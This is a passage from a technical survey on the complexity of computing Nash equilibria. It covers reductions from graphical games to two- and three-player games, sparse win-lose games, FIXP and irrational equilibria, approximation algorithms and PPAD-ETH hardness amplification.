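The representatives' picks must reproduce the payoffs on the graph, so some players cannot share a group. In the addition gadget, the payoff of the auxiliary player w depends on the inputs x and y and the output z. If one representative had both w and x in its group, it could never pick both at once, so w's payoff could not depend on x. If one representative had both x and y, w could never play against both at once. So a player cannot share a group with anyone who affects its payoff, and neither can two players who affect the same third player.

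We can treat the groups as colours. If every player has at most d neighbours, at most d + d(d − 1) = d² other players lie within two steps of any given player. With d² + 1 colours, we can therefore colour the players one after another and always find a colour not yet used within two steps. The hard graphical game has d = 3, so ten colours, and hence ten representatives, are enough.

When the representatives' picks include a player v and everyone who affects v, v's representative earns what v would earn on the graph from those actions. Otherwise the representative earns nothing from the graph. A player's conditional strategy is the probability of each of its actions, given that its representative picks that player. If a representative picks v and action a, its expected payoff from the graph is the probability that the other representatives pick all the players who affect v, multiplied by what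 v would expect from a if those players followed their conditional strategies. That probability is the same for all of v's actions, so the representative ranks them as v would. The players who affect v all have different representatives, who randomise independently, as the players on the graph do.

One therefore translates an equilibrium back by giving each player on the graph its conditional strategy. If a representative picks v with total probability 0.4, and picks v together with action 1 with probability 0.1, then v plays 1 with probability 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. This strategy is undefined if the representative never picks v.

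### Matching pennies at high stakes

A small example shows how that can happen. Let x and y be output players, and let u and w be their auxiliary players. Two constant gadgets fix x at 1/2 and y at 1/4. Player u has an expected payoff of 1/2 from action 0 and x from action 1. Player w has an expected payoff of 1/4 from action 0 and y from action 1. Players x and y each earn 1 for choosing a different action from their auxiliary player. Each player's payoff depends on only one other player, so two colours are enough. The row player represents x and y, and the column player represents u and w.

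With these payoffs alone, there is an equilibrium in which the row player always picks x and the column player always picks u, so it contains no value for y. Each player earns 1/2, and neither can gain by switching to y or w, because those strategies give a payoff only when played against each other.

Daskalakis and colleagues prevent this by adding a game that Goldberg calls generalised matching pennies. Two players each choose one of n options. If they choose the same one, the first player, the pursuer, wins a fixed amount from the second, the evader. Otherwise both payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random. If the evader favoured an option, the pursuer would choose it, and the evader would then avoid it.

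In the packed game, the representatives form pairs, and within a pair each member of one group has a counterpart in the other. The pursuer gains M when the two picks are counterparts, and the evader loses M. The stake does not depend on the actions chosen for the picked players, so it does not affect the choice between a player's actions. In the example, let u be the counterpart of x and w the counterpart of y, and let M = 10. The row player is the pursuer, and its payoff comes first:

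| | (u, 0) | (u, 1) | (w, 0) | (w, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(x, 0)** | 10, −9.5 | 11, −10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **(x, 1)** | 11, −9.5 | 10, −9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **(y, 0)** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, −9.75 | 11, −10 |
| **(y, 1)** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 11, −9.75 | 10, −9 |

In equilibrium the column player picks u and w with probability 1/2 each. It loses 9.5 on average when x meets u and 9.75 when y meets w, so the row player keeps the column player indifferent by picking x with probability 39/77, about 0.506, and y with probability about 0.494. The row player plays (x, 0) and (x, 1) with probability 0.253 each, (y, 0) with 0.370 and (y, 1) with 0.123. The conditional probabilities of action 1 are exactly 1/2 for x and 1/4 for y, as the gadgets require.

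The argument for larger groups is similar. Suppose each representative has k players, payoffs on the graph lie between 0 and 1, and M is greater than 2k. Then in every equilibrium each representative picks each of its players with a probability within 1/M of the even share 1/k. Suppose instead that the pursuer picked some player i with probability below 1/k − 1/M. It would then pick another player j with probability above 1/k. The evader's expected loss from the stakes would be more than 1 higher at the counterpart of j than at the counterpart of i. Payoffs on the graph differ by at most 1, so the evader would never pick the counterpart of j, and the pursuer would earn at most 1 by picking j. But the evader would have to pick some other counterpart with probability above 1/k, and the pursuer would earn more than M/k, which exceeds 2, by picking the player matched with it. So the pursuer would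 never pick j, which is a contradiction. Similar reasoning covers the evader and probabilities that are too large.

### How much accuracy the packing costs

The even split also limits how much the error grows. In the example, the column player's payoffs from (u, 0) and (u, 1) differ by the probability that the row player picks x, which is at least 0.4, times the distance of x from 1/2. In a 0.01-well-supported equilibrium, the column player can use both actions only if x is within 0.01/0.4 = 0.025 of 1/2. If x were further away, the column player would use only one action for u, and the row player's best response would push x to the opposite side of 1/2.

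The loss is greater when a payoff depends on several players at once. Suppose four representatives have 25 players each, and one of them picks the auxiliary player w of an addition gadget. That representative receives w's payoff only if the other three pick x, y and z, which happens with probability about 1/25³ = 1/15,625. A payoff difference of 0.01 on the graph therefore shrinks to less than a millionth in the packed game. Daskalakis and colleagues require an error of at most ε(1/k − 1/M)ᵈ in the packed game to guarantee an error of at most ε on the graph. This loss is polynomial for fixed d, and it does not harm their proof because the graphical game already needs an exponentially small ε.

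### Ten players, then four, then three

In *Reducibility Among Equilibrium Problems*, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) reduced games with any constant number of players to four-player games through graphical games. Their paper is dated 17 August, about a month before the PPAD-completeness proof for four players. The reduction from ten players to four relies on how the gadgets fit together.

In the arithmetic gadgets, each auxiliary player affects only its own output player, and each output player depends only on its own auxiliary player. No two auxiliary players affect the same player, so they can all have colour 1. The comparison and logic gates have no auxiliary player, but adding a player that copies the gate's output makes them fit the same pattern. The old output player then counts as the auxiliary player and the copy as the output player.

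That leaves colours 2, 3 and 4 for the output players. A conflict arises only when an auxiliary player depends on two output players of the same colour. Inserting a copy gadget removes the conflict, because the auxiliary player can then depend on the copy, which can have another colour. An auxiliary player depends on at most three output players, so three colours are enough for the output players and four for the whole graph.

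For three players, the addition gadget itself is the obstacle. Player w depends on x, y and z, so these four players need four different colours. The two independent proofs for three players got around this in different ways. Daskalakis and colleagues later published a gadget in which one player holds two numbers at once. That player, t, has three actions, 0, 1 and ∗. To add x and y, the gadget does the following:

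1. It makes another player s play 1 with probability x/8, and makes t play 1 with probability y/8.
2. An auxiliary player compares the sum of these two numbers with the probability that t plays ∗, and the payoffs push that probability to (x + y)/8.
3. A final gadget multiplies the probability of ∗ by 8.

For x = 0.3 and y = 0.5, player s plays 1 with probability 0.0375, t plays 1 with probability 0.0625 and ∗ with probability 0.1, and the output is 0.8. The auxiliary player that does the comparison depends only on s and t, because t carries both the second input and the sum. Dividing by 8 lets both numbers fit within t's total probability of 1. Multiplying by 8 at the end also multiplies the error, and the output is correct to within 81ε, compared with ε for the ordinary addition gadget. The reduction still works because 81 is a constant.

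The colouring must also stay valid when gadgets are connected. Daskalakis and colleagues put two copy gadgets in a row between any two gadgets they connect. This places three players between the output of one and the input of the other, which is enough for a valid colouring whatever colours the output and input have. If the output has colour 1 and the input has colour 2, for example, the players in between can have colours 2, 3 and 1.

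### Why two colours are enough after all

With two colours, a player could depend on only one other player, so no gadget could add two numbers. This obstacle made two-player games look easier, and the papers leading up to the three-player theorem conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for such games.

The colouring condition is stricter than necessary. Player w needs to face x and y together only if its payoff depends on the combination of their actions. In the addition gadget it does not, because w's expected payoff from action 0 is x + y. The representative who picks (w, 0) can earn 1 whenever the other representative picks (x, 1) or (y, 1). These two events never happen together, but their expected payoffs still add. If the other representative picks each of its k players with probability 1/k, the expected payoff is x/k + y/k, which is w's payoff on the graph divided by k.

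Two representatives are therefore enough if the game is polymatrix (each payoff is a sum over neighbours) and its graph is bipartite (the players divide into two sides, with every edge running between them). The hard graphical game is polymatrix once it uses the modified logic gates. The extra copying players make its graph bipartite, with the output players on one side and the auxiliary players on the other.

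The example above shows the difference if we replace the gadget that fixes y at 1/4 with one that sets y = x/2. Player w's expected payoff is then x/2 from action 0 and y from action 1, so w depends on both x and y, which have the same representative. In the table, the column player earns 1/2 for (w, 0) when the row player picks (x, 1), and 1 for (w, 1) when the row player picks (y, 1). Everything else stays the same. With M = 10, the row player picks x with probability 0.5063 and y with probability 0.4937 in equilibrium. The conditional probability of action 1 is 0.5 for x and 0.2564 for y, but it should be 0.25 for y.

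This error occurs even in an exact equilibrium. Under the stricter colouring, an uneven split was harmless because it multiplied all of a player's payoffs by the same factor. Here it distorts the comparison because the contributions of x and y have different weights, 0.5063 and 0.4937. Raising the stake to M = 1,000 brings y to 0.25006. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore choose a much larger stake for two players, M = 6tn/ε for a graph with n players in total and t actions each. They allow an error of ε/n in the two-player game. Half of the permitted error ε on the graph then covers the uneven split, and the other half covers the players' own deviations from best responses. The permitted error shrinks by a factor of n, rather than roughly n³, because no payoff requires several representatives to coincide.

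### The two-player theorem

Chen and Deng (2005), in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium*, built their two-player game directly from the Brouwer problem in the coloured cube. Each player has K nodes with two actions each, where K is polynomial in the size of the instance. One player's nodes hold numbers, and the other's serve as auxiliary players. The base game is again a matching-pennies game, with stake M = 2K⁴·2⁴ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of cubelets along each side of the cube. This stake is exponentially large, but it can be written with polynomially many digits. Each gadget uses one auxiliary node and up to three of the others, and changes the payoffs of the base game by amounts between 0 and 1.

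Chen and Deng also read off a node's value differently. They use the probability of its action 1 without dividing by the node's total probability, which they call its capacity. This makes the halving in the example exact, since the row player plays (x, 1) with probability 0.2532 and (y, 1) with probability 0.1266. An uneven split changes only the largest value a node can hold, which is its capacity and is always close to 1/K.

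Their error is ε = 1/(K·2⁴ⁿ), again exponentially small because of the cube. A calculation with the numbers of Daskalakis and colleagues shows that the packing loses only a polynomial factor. Suppose finding an equilibrium with error ε is hard for a suitable graphical game with n players and two actions each. The two-player game then has n actions per player, a stake of M = 12n/ε and an error of ε/n. Dividing its payoffs by M, so that they range over an interval of length about 1, reduces the error to about ε²/(12n²). If ε is inverse-polynomial in n, so is this error.

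The high-dimensional cube of Chen, Deng and Teng supplied the remaining piece, a starting problem that is hard with inverse-polynomial error. Their theorem that two-player games have no FPTAS unless PPAD is contained in P extends to any larger fixed number of players, since one can add players who have no influence on the others. Packing the graphical game into two players could not also rule out a PTAS, because even a constant ε on the graph would become an error of order 1/n² in the two-player game.

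For two players, finding an exact equilibrium is also PPAD-complete. It is at least as hard as finding an approximate one, and it is in PPAD because the rational equilibria are short enough to write down.

### Sparse games and payoffs of 0 and 1

The packed two-player game is sparse. When a representative picks a player of the graph, it can earn a non-zero payoff only if the other representative picks that player's counterpart or one of its at most three neighbours. Each player of the graph has two actions, so every row and column of either payoff matrix has at most eight non-zero entries. A game is k-sparse if no row or column of either matrix has more than k non-zero entries. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding an equilibrium with inverse-polynomial error is PPAD-hard for 10-sparse games. This result later became a starting point for market reductions, because markets with few traders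 per good are easier to build from sparse games.

A separate restriction limits every payoff to 0 or 1, which gives a win-lose game. Abbott, Kane and Valiant reduced general two-player games to win-lose games for exact equilibria, and Chen, Teng and Valiant showed that the same construction works for inverse-polynomial error. The resulting games are not sparse, because it takes many 1s to imitate a large payoff.

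The two restrictions are hard to combine because the matching-pennies device needs stakes of M and −M. Adding M to all the evader's payoffs would remove the negative ones but fill nearly every cell of the table with M. Liu and Sheng proved hardness for win-lose games with about log n ones in each row and column. *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024) still lists games with a constant number of ones as an open problem and calls them, in a certain sense, the simplest two-player games.

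Two ones were already known to be too few for hardness, since Codenotti and colleagues had found a polynomial-time algorithm for 2-sparse win-lose games. According to *(In)Existence of Equilibria for 2-Players, 2-Values Games with Concave Valuations* (2020), Chen and his co-authors found one that requires only that each action wins against at most two of the opponent's actions, with no limit on how many actions win against the same opposing action.

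Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games*, closed the gap between the easy and hard cases by proving that finding an equilibrium with inverse-polynomial error is PPAD-hard for 3-sparse win-lose games. Their proof starts by reducing Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete circuit problem whose wires take the values 0, 1 and undetermined, to a bipartite polymatrix game. In this game, every player has two actions, depends on at most two others and affects at most two others, and all payoffs are 0, 1 or 2. Using only payoffs of 0 and 1 in the polymatrix game would have required more non-zero entries per player and led to a sparsity of at least four.

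The packing then needs a new way to force an even split, without negative or large payoffs. With n players on each side of the graph, each representative has 2n ordinary actions, one pair for each of its players, and n + 2 additional ones. Each pair and each additional action occupies one place on a circle of 2n + 2 places. Outside the block of the table that holds the graph's payoffs, the row player earns a payoff only if the column player's place is n + 1 steps ahead of its own, and the column player only if it is n + 2 steps ahead. The payoff is 8 if the player earning it uses an additional action and the other player uses an ordinary one, and 1 otherwise.

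The chase depends on the payoff of 8. Suppose the column player never uses the additional action that gives some ordinary row a payoff of 1. That row then gets payoffs only from the graph, at most 2 from each of at most two of the column player's pairs. Its expected payoff is at most four times the probability of the more likely pair, while the additional row aimed at that pair has an expected payoff of eight times that probability. The row player therefore does not play the ordinary row. Batziou and colleagues follow such omissions around the circle until no actions are left to play, which is impossible. So in every equilibrium, both players use all their additional actions and all their pairs. A player who mixes between actions must be indifferent between them, so the additional actions with a payoff of 8 must all have the same expected payoff. This requires the opponent to play all its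 pairs with equal probability.

Each ordinary row or column has at most two non-zero entries from the graph and one from the circle, so the game is 3-sparse. Its payoffs are 0, 1, 2 and 8. Finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium of such a game with m actions per player is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/(48m).

The last stage turns the payoffs of 8 and 2 into 1s while keeping the game 3-sparse. Batziou and colleagues replace a column that contains a large payoff with several columns whose probabilities are forced into a fixed relation:

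- **Halving.** Two new columns have probabilities c₁ and c₂, and new rows force c₂ = 2c₁. A payoff of 8 in the old column becomes a payoff of 4 in the second new column. If c₁ = 0.1, for example, then c₂ = 0.2, and both 8 × 0.1 and 4 × 0.2 give 0.8. Repeating the step turns 4 into 2. It cannot go further, because one of the new rows itself contains a payoff of 2.
- **Merging.** Some rows had two 8s and now have two 2s. Three new columns with c₁ = c₂ + c₃ replace the two columns that contain them. The row's payoff 2c₂ + 2c₃ equals 2c₁, so a single 2 is enough.
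- **Splitting.** New columns with equal probabilities let two 1s replace the remaining 2.

Without the merging step, a row with two 2s would end up with four 1s, and the result would hold only for 4-sparse games.

Halving takes four steps, two for each player, and merging and splitting take two steps each. Each of the eight steps shrinks the error for which hardness is proved by a factor of about n², so hardness at an error of order 1/n becomes hardness at an error of order 1/n¹⁷. This error is small, but no hardness result for 3-sparse win-lose games with n actions per player could reach an error above 3/n, because uniform play by both players is already an equilibrium with that error. Every action then earns at most 3/n, so neither player can gain more than 3/n by switching.

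## Games with r players: exact and approximate equilibria

The two-player theorem extends to every larger fixed number of players by padding. The reduction adds r − 2 players to a two-player game, each with one action and a constant payoff of 0. The original two players' payoffs do not depend on the new players' actions, so a profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the larger game exactly when its first two strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game. If every player must have n actions, the new players can have n actions that all give them a payoff of 0. The payoff table then has r·nʳ entries, which is polynomial in n because r is fixed.

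For every fixed r ≥ 2 and every c > 0, finding an n⁻ᶜ-Nash equilibrium of an r-player game is PPAD-hard, and a path-following argument through simplices places the problem in PPAD. Padding makes the exact problem PPAD-hard too, but with three or more players it is not in PPAD, because its solutions may be irrational.

### Nash's poker game

Two-player games have rational equilibria because the equilibrium conditions are linear once the supports are fixed. With three players, the expected payoffs contain products of two players' probabilities, so the conditions are quadratic.

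The three-player poker game in Nash's paper shows how this leads to irrational probabilities. Each player puts two chips into the pot and draws a card, which is high or low with equal probability. The players then take turns to pass or bet two more chips. Once someone bets, each of the others either calls, by adding two chips, or folds. Among the players who bet or called, those with the highest card split the pot. If nobody bets, everyone takes their two chips back.

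In the only equilibrium, players call with a high card and fold with a low one. Player 1 bets on a high card with probability a and never bets on a low one. If the others have passed, player 3 always bets on a high card and bluffs on a low card with probability c. After player 1 passes, player 2 mixes between betting and passing, and so must be indifferent between them, with either card.

Take the low card first. If player 2 passes, player 3 bets with probability (1 + c)/2, and player 2 folds and loses two chips, for an expected loss of 1 + c. If player 2 bets, the bet wins four chips when both opponents hold low cards and loses four otherwise. Player 1, having passed, holds a low card with probability 1/(2 − a), so the expected loss is 4 − 4/(2 − a). Indifference requires

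c = (2 − 3a)/(2 − a).

The same calculation for a high card gives c = (5 − a)/(8 − 2a). Equating the two expressions gives 5a² − 21a + 6 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is a = (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308. This number is irrational, although every payoff in the game is a whole number of chips.

### Exact equilibria and FIXP

Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP to classify problems with such solutions. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) states the definition in terms of circuits with rational constants and gates for +, −, ×, ÷, min and max. A problem is in FIXP if one can turn each instance into such a circuit, computing a continuous function from a cube [0,1]ᵈ to itself, so that every fixed point of the function yields a solution.

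Nash's own existence proof places equilibria in this class. Let x(i,j) be the probability with which player i plays action j, and let g(i,j) be the amount player i would gain by switching to action j. Nash's function replaces x(i,j) with

(x(i,j) + max{0, g(i,j)}) / (1 + Σₗ max{0, g(i,l)}).

At an equilibrium no gain is positive, so the function leaves x unchanged. Conversely, suppose x is a fixed point. Player i's gains average to zero when weighted by that player's own probabilities, so some action j with positive probability has g(i,j) ≤ 0. For that action the formula reduces to x(i,j) divided by the denominator. Since x is a fixed point, the result must equal x(i,j), so the denominator is 1 and no action offers player i a gain. The gains are polynomials in the probabilities, so the permitted gates are enough to compute the function.

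Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact equilibrium is also FIXP-hard with three players, which *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) describes as their central result. FIXP circuits can multiply two variables. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that restricting the circuits to addition, maxima and multiplication by constants, which makes their functions piecewise linear, gives the class PPAD. *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020) places FIXP between P and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and probably closer to PSPACE. A computer can quickly check a solution to a PPAD problem, but it cannot write out an irrational fixed point exactly in finitely many digits.

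### Almost an equilibrium, or near one

A rational strategy profile can approximate an irrational equilibrium in two ways. It can nearly satisfy the equilibrium conditions, as an ε-Nash equilibrium does, or its probabilities can be within δ of those of some exact equilibrium. In *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, Yannakakis (2008) calls finding the first kind of approximation the "almost" problem and finding the second the "near" problem. PPAD-completeness for three or more players applies only to the almost problem.

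A strategy profile close to an exact equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each player has n strategies, and every probability is within δ of its value in an exact equilibrium, no player can gain more than rnδ by switching strategies. But an approximate equilibrium need not be close to an exact one, because products of probabilities can make payoff differences extremely small.

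The graphical games described earlier provide an example. One player plays 1 with probability 1/2, and copy and multiplication gadgets square this number 30 times, giving 2^(−2³⁰). A final player earns 1 if both they and the last output player play 1, and nothing otherwise. In every exact equilibrium the final player plays 1 with probability 1. If this player plays 0 instead and the others keep their strategies, the loss is only 2^(−2³⁰). The resulting profile is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 2^(−2³⁰), but it is far from every exact equilibrium. The game has about 120 players, yet an ε small enough to exclude this profile takes more than a billion binary digits to write down. The same problem arises in the normal-form game obtained by packing the players into ten representatives.

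With two players, an exponentially small ε is enough to recover an exact equilibrium. Given an ε-well-supported equilibrium, a linear program finds the smallest error achievable by profiles that use only the same actions. This minimum is a fraction with polynomially many digits, so it is either 0 or at least some exponentially small bound. If ε is below that bound, the minimum must be 0, and the linear program returns an exact equilibrium.

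For three or more players, the near problem appears to be much harder than the almost problem. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) recounts Etessami and Yannakakis's proof that finding a rational profile within δ of an exact equilibrium is complete for FIXPₐ, a version of FIXP with rational outputs. Approximating even one probability to within a constant below 1/2 is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, which is not known to be in NP.

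### From r players to three, and to two

Removing players from a game is harder than adding them by padding, and how many can be removed depends on whether the equilibrium has to be exact. Bubelis (1979) gave a reduction from games with any number of players to three-player games that preserves exact equilibria. Feige and Talgam (2010), in *A Direct Reduction from k-Player to 2-Player Approximate Nash Equilibrium*, call such a reduction direct. Each action of an original player corresponds to an action in the new game, and rescaling these actions' probabilities to sum to 1 recovers an equilibrium of the original game.

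No such reduction to two players can exist. It would have to turn the two-player game's rational equilibria into equilibria of the original game, but rescaling fractions gives fractions, and the equilibrium of Nash's poker game is irrational. Any other polynomial-time map that outputs fractions fails for the same reason.

Feige and Talgam therefore gave an approximate reduction from r-player games to two-player games. A payoff in an r-player game depends on products of r − 1 probabilities, while in a two-player game it is linear in the opponent's probabilities. Their reduction handles these products by first building a polymatrix game whose gadgets multiply using only linear payoffs.

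The simpler of their two multiplication gadgets works by counting. To multiply 0.345 by 0.525, it compares each number with the thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The numbers pass three and five thresholds respectively, so both comparisons are positive for 3 × 5 = 15 of the 100 pairs. Adding up the outputs of an AND gate for each pair and dividing by 100 gives 0.15, compared with a true product of about 0.181. With 100 thresholds the result is 0.1768. Each multiplication takes on the order of 1/ε² players, which is too many when ε is exponentially small, so they also designed a gadget whose size is proportional to log(1/ε).

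Two players then represent everyone in the polymatrix game. As in the earlier packing, a matching-pennies game keeps them from ignoring any player they represent. Feige and Talgam combine it with an imitation game, in which one player is rewarded for matching the other's choice, so the polymatrix game need not be bipartite. Solving the r-player game to within ε requires solving the two-player game to within an error polynomial in ε and 1/s, where s is the size of the original game.

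The reduction does not go through END-OF-LINE. It also gives another proof that finding approximate equilibria of r-player games is in PPAD, since finding two-player equilibria is in PPAD. The indirect route through END-OF-LINE is still stronger in one respect, because it converts the problem of finding an r-player equilibrium with exponentially small error into a two-player problem with only inverse-polynomial error. Feige and Talgam left a direct reduction of this kind as an open problem.

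### Constant error and PPAD-ETH

The number of players matters again when the error is constant. The quasi-polynomial algorithm based on small supports works for any fixed number of players, so the evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm depends on the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD (PPAD-ETH), as in Rubinstein's two-player theorem.

PPAD-ETH assumes that solving END-OF-LINE takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the combined length of the descriptions of the successor and predecessor circuits. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than n by polylogarithmic factors. Since Rubinstein's game has about N = 2^√n actions, an algorithm with running time N^((log N)^(1−ξ)), for some constant ξ > 0, would solve END-OF-LINE in time about 2^(n^(1−ξ/2)), which PPAD-ETH excludes. OpenAI's refutation of the original exponential time hypothesis, which Fortnow and Gasarch noted on their blog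 *Computational Complexity* in October 2026, does not refute PPAD-ETH. The new algorithms for satisfiability save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which the tilde already allows.

The constant error in Rubinstein's theorem is tiny, and much larger errors are within reach. A two-player algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees an error of 1/2 in three steps:

1. Pick any row x, and let the column player choose a best response y to it.
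2. Find the row player's best response x′ to y.
3. Let the row player play x and x′ with probability 1/2 each, and let the column player play y.

The row player can lose only when playing x, and y is a best response to x, so the column player can lose only the rest of the time. Each player can therefore lose at most 1, and only half of the time.

Later algorithms mostly follow a plan by Tsaknakis and Spirakis. They treat the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching strategies as a function of the profile, descend until no small change reduces it, and then mix the resulting strategies with others. This brought the error down to 0.3393 in 2008 and, with a refinement, to 1/3 in 2022. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reached about 0.30954 by choosing the mixture differently. Li and Li began this work after Davit Gondauri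 wrote to them about a preprint that improved on 1/3 by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. OpenAI's Codex proposed candidate algorithms and developed the proof. A later preprint by Gondauri gives 0.30919, according to *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026).

Symmetric games allow a slightly smaller error. Let A be the row player's payoff matrix, and consider a zero-sum game in which the first side picks a pair of actions (i, j), the second side picks an action k, and the first side wins A(i,k) − A(k,j). If the value v of this game is at most 1/3, both players of the original game can use an optimal strategy for the second side, which gives a 1/3-Nash equilibrium. If v is larger, the distribution of i in an optimal strategy for the first side earns at least 2v against itself. When both players use this distribution, neither can gain more than 1 − 2v by deviating, which is less than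 1/3. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) improves this strategy in repeated small steps, and the error approaches 1 − 1/√2, about 0.293.

### Guarantees for more players

An algorithm that finds an α-Nash equilibrium in r-player games yields one that finds a 1/(2 − α)-Nash equilibrium in (r + 1)-player games. The new algorithm fixes an action s for the added player, runs the old algorithm on the remaining r-player game, and computes the added player's best response b to the result. The added player then plays s with probability θ = 1/(2 − α) and b otherwise. By deviating, each original player can gain at most α against s and at most 1 against b, which is at most θα + (1 − θ) = θ on average. The added player loses at most 1 when playing s and nothing when playing b, so its expected loss is also at most θ.

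A single player can pick the best action, so α = 0 for r = 1, and the rule gives 1 − 1/r for r players, which is 1/2 for two and 2/3 for three. Starting instead from 0.3095 for two players, the rule gives 0.592 for three. Li, Li and Deng improved on this with a direct algorithm for three players that guarantees an error arbitrarily close to 1/2. They found it with LegoNE, a system that combines a language model with automated worst-case analysis.

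Starting the player-by-player extension from a better bound helps little when there are many players. If it starts from an error of 1/2 for three players, it gives 1 − 1/(r − 1) for r players, which is almost the same as 1 − 1/r when r is large. Tang and colleagues replaced the extension with an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts all the strategies and keeps a record of earlier adjustments. It guarantees an error of 1 − σ/r for any fixed σ below about 1.5867, once r is large enough. This guarantee still tends to 1 as r grows, and an error of 1 is trivial because every profile is a 1-Nash equilibrium.

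### Hardness at every constant below 1

In October 2026, Deng, Li, Wang and Zhang proved, under PPAD-ETH, that for every constant ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* reduces the problem of finding a δ-Nash equilibrium of a k-player game G, for any constant δ, to that of finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a C-player game H with payoffs of 0 and 1. Every ε-Nash equilibrium of H can be converted into a δ-Nash equilibrium of G, even if ε is as large as 0.99. The number C depends on k, δ and ε but not on the number of actions.

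An action in H is a list of t tuples, where each tuple names one action for every player of G. The payoffs come from t rounds of filtering:

1. Each of the C players places a mass of 1/C on the list they choose.
2. In each round, the current tuples on the lists, weighted by their remaining mass, give a probability distribution over each G-player's actions. A tuple's score is the average expected payoff of its actions against these distributions.
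3. The filter removes a fixed fraction of the remaining mass, taking it from lists whose current tuples have low scores.
4. After the last round, a player earns 1 if their list has never lost any mass, and 0 otherwise.

If k = 2, δ = 0.1, ε = 0.9 and the filter removes 2% of the remaining mass in each round, less than 5% of the mass is left after 149 rounds. Only lists with their full mass earn anything, so the players' average payoff is below 0.05 whatever they do.

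The translation from a profile of H back to G runs the same filter on the average of the C players' mixed strategies. After scoring in each round, it tests whether at least 96% of the mass lies on tuples with scores within 0.02 of the highest possible score. If so, the current distributions over the two G-players' actions form an equilibrium of G with error at most 0.08. On the 96%, each player's action falls short of a best response by at most 2 × 0.02, because the score averages over two players. The remaining 4% adds at most 0.04 to the error.

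The test must succeed in some round. If it failed in every round, more than 4% of the mass would always score well below the top, and the filter, which takes only 2%, would never reach a tuple with the highest score. A list of each round's highest-scoring tuple would therefore keep its full mass. In H the masses depend on the players' random choices, but with many players they stay close to their averages, so any player who switched to this list would expect a payoff of at least 0.95. Since the average payoff is below 0.05, the average gain from switching would exceed 0.9, which is impossible in a 0.9-Nash equilibrium.

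For fixed t and C, the construction takes polynomial time and needs no unproved assumption. Suppose that, for some constant ε below 1, every fixed number of players had a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium. Then there would be such an algorithm for every constant error, including the errors for which Rubinstein's theorem rules one out for two players. Under PPAD-ETH, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium therefore requires quasi-polynomial time for every constant ε below 1, once the number of players is large enough.

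That number can be enormous. In the example, the proof's formula gives a C with more than 700 digits. The 1 − 1/r guarantee shows that an error of 0.9 is easy to achieve with up to ten players, so hardness for this error begins somewhere between eleven and C players.

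## Which graphical games stay hard, and at what accuracy

The graphical game that encodes END-OF-LINE has a graph with cycles and players with three neighbours, the players' interests conflict in no particular pattern, and the permitted error is small. Changing these features one at a time shows when the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time.

### Paths, trees and narrow graphs

Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg's algorithm for two-action games finds exact equilibria on paths and cycles. It develops an idea of Kearns, Littman and Singh, which is to move along the path and record, for each player, which probabilities are compatible with each probability of the next player.

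Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities with which the first three players on a path play action 1. Suppose player 1 prefers action 1 when p₂ > 0.4 and action 0 when p₂ < 0.4. Plotted with p₂ on the horizontal axis, the compatible pairs (p₂, p₁) form three segments: p₁ = 0 up to p₂ = 0.4, p₁ = 1 from there on, and a vertical segment joining them. Suppose also that player 2 gains p₁ + p₃ − 1 by playing 1 instead of 0. If p₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, player 1 plays 0, so player 2 is indifferent only when p₃ = 1. If p₂ lies between 0.4 and 1, player 1 plays 1, so p₃ must be 0. At p₂ = 0.4, player 1 can play 1 with probability 1 − p₃, so every p₃ is possible. Every p₃ is also possible at p₂ = 0 and p₂ = 1. The compatible pairs (p₃, p₂) therefore form five segments, all parallel to the axes. Each further player on a path adds only a few segments, and the whole computation takes quadratic time.

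On a tree, a player with two children has to combine two such records, and the number of segments can multiply from level to level. Littman, Kearns and Singh proposed keeping only part of each record to find one equilibrium in polynomial time. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg showed that this algorithm's output is not always an equilibrium, and that algorithms which keep the full records take exponential time on some trees of bounded degree. They also proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two-action games with at most three neighbours per player and constant pathwidth. A graph has small pathwidth if one can sweep across it while tracking only a few vertices at a time.

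Games on even simpler graphs are hard when players have more actions. A two-player game is a polymatrix game on a single edge, so even that graph is hard if the number of actions is unlimited. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete for polymatrix games on trees when each player has 20 actions. Neither result covers trees whose players have two actions.

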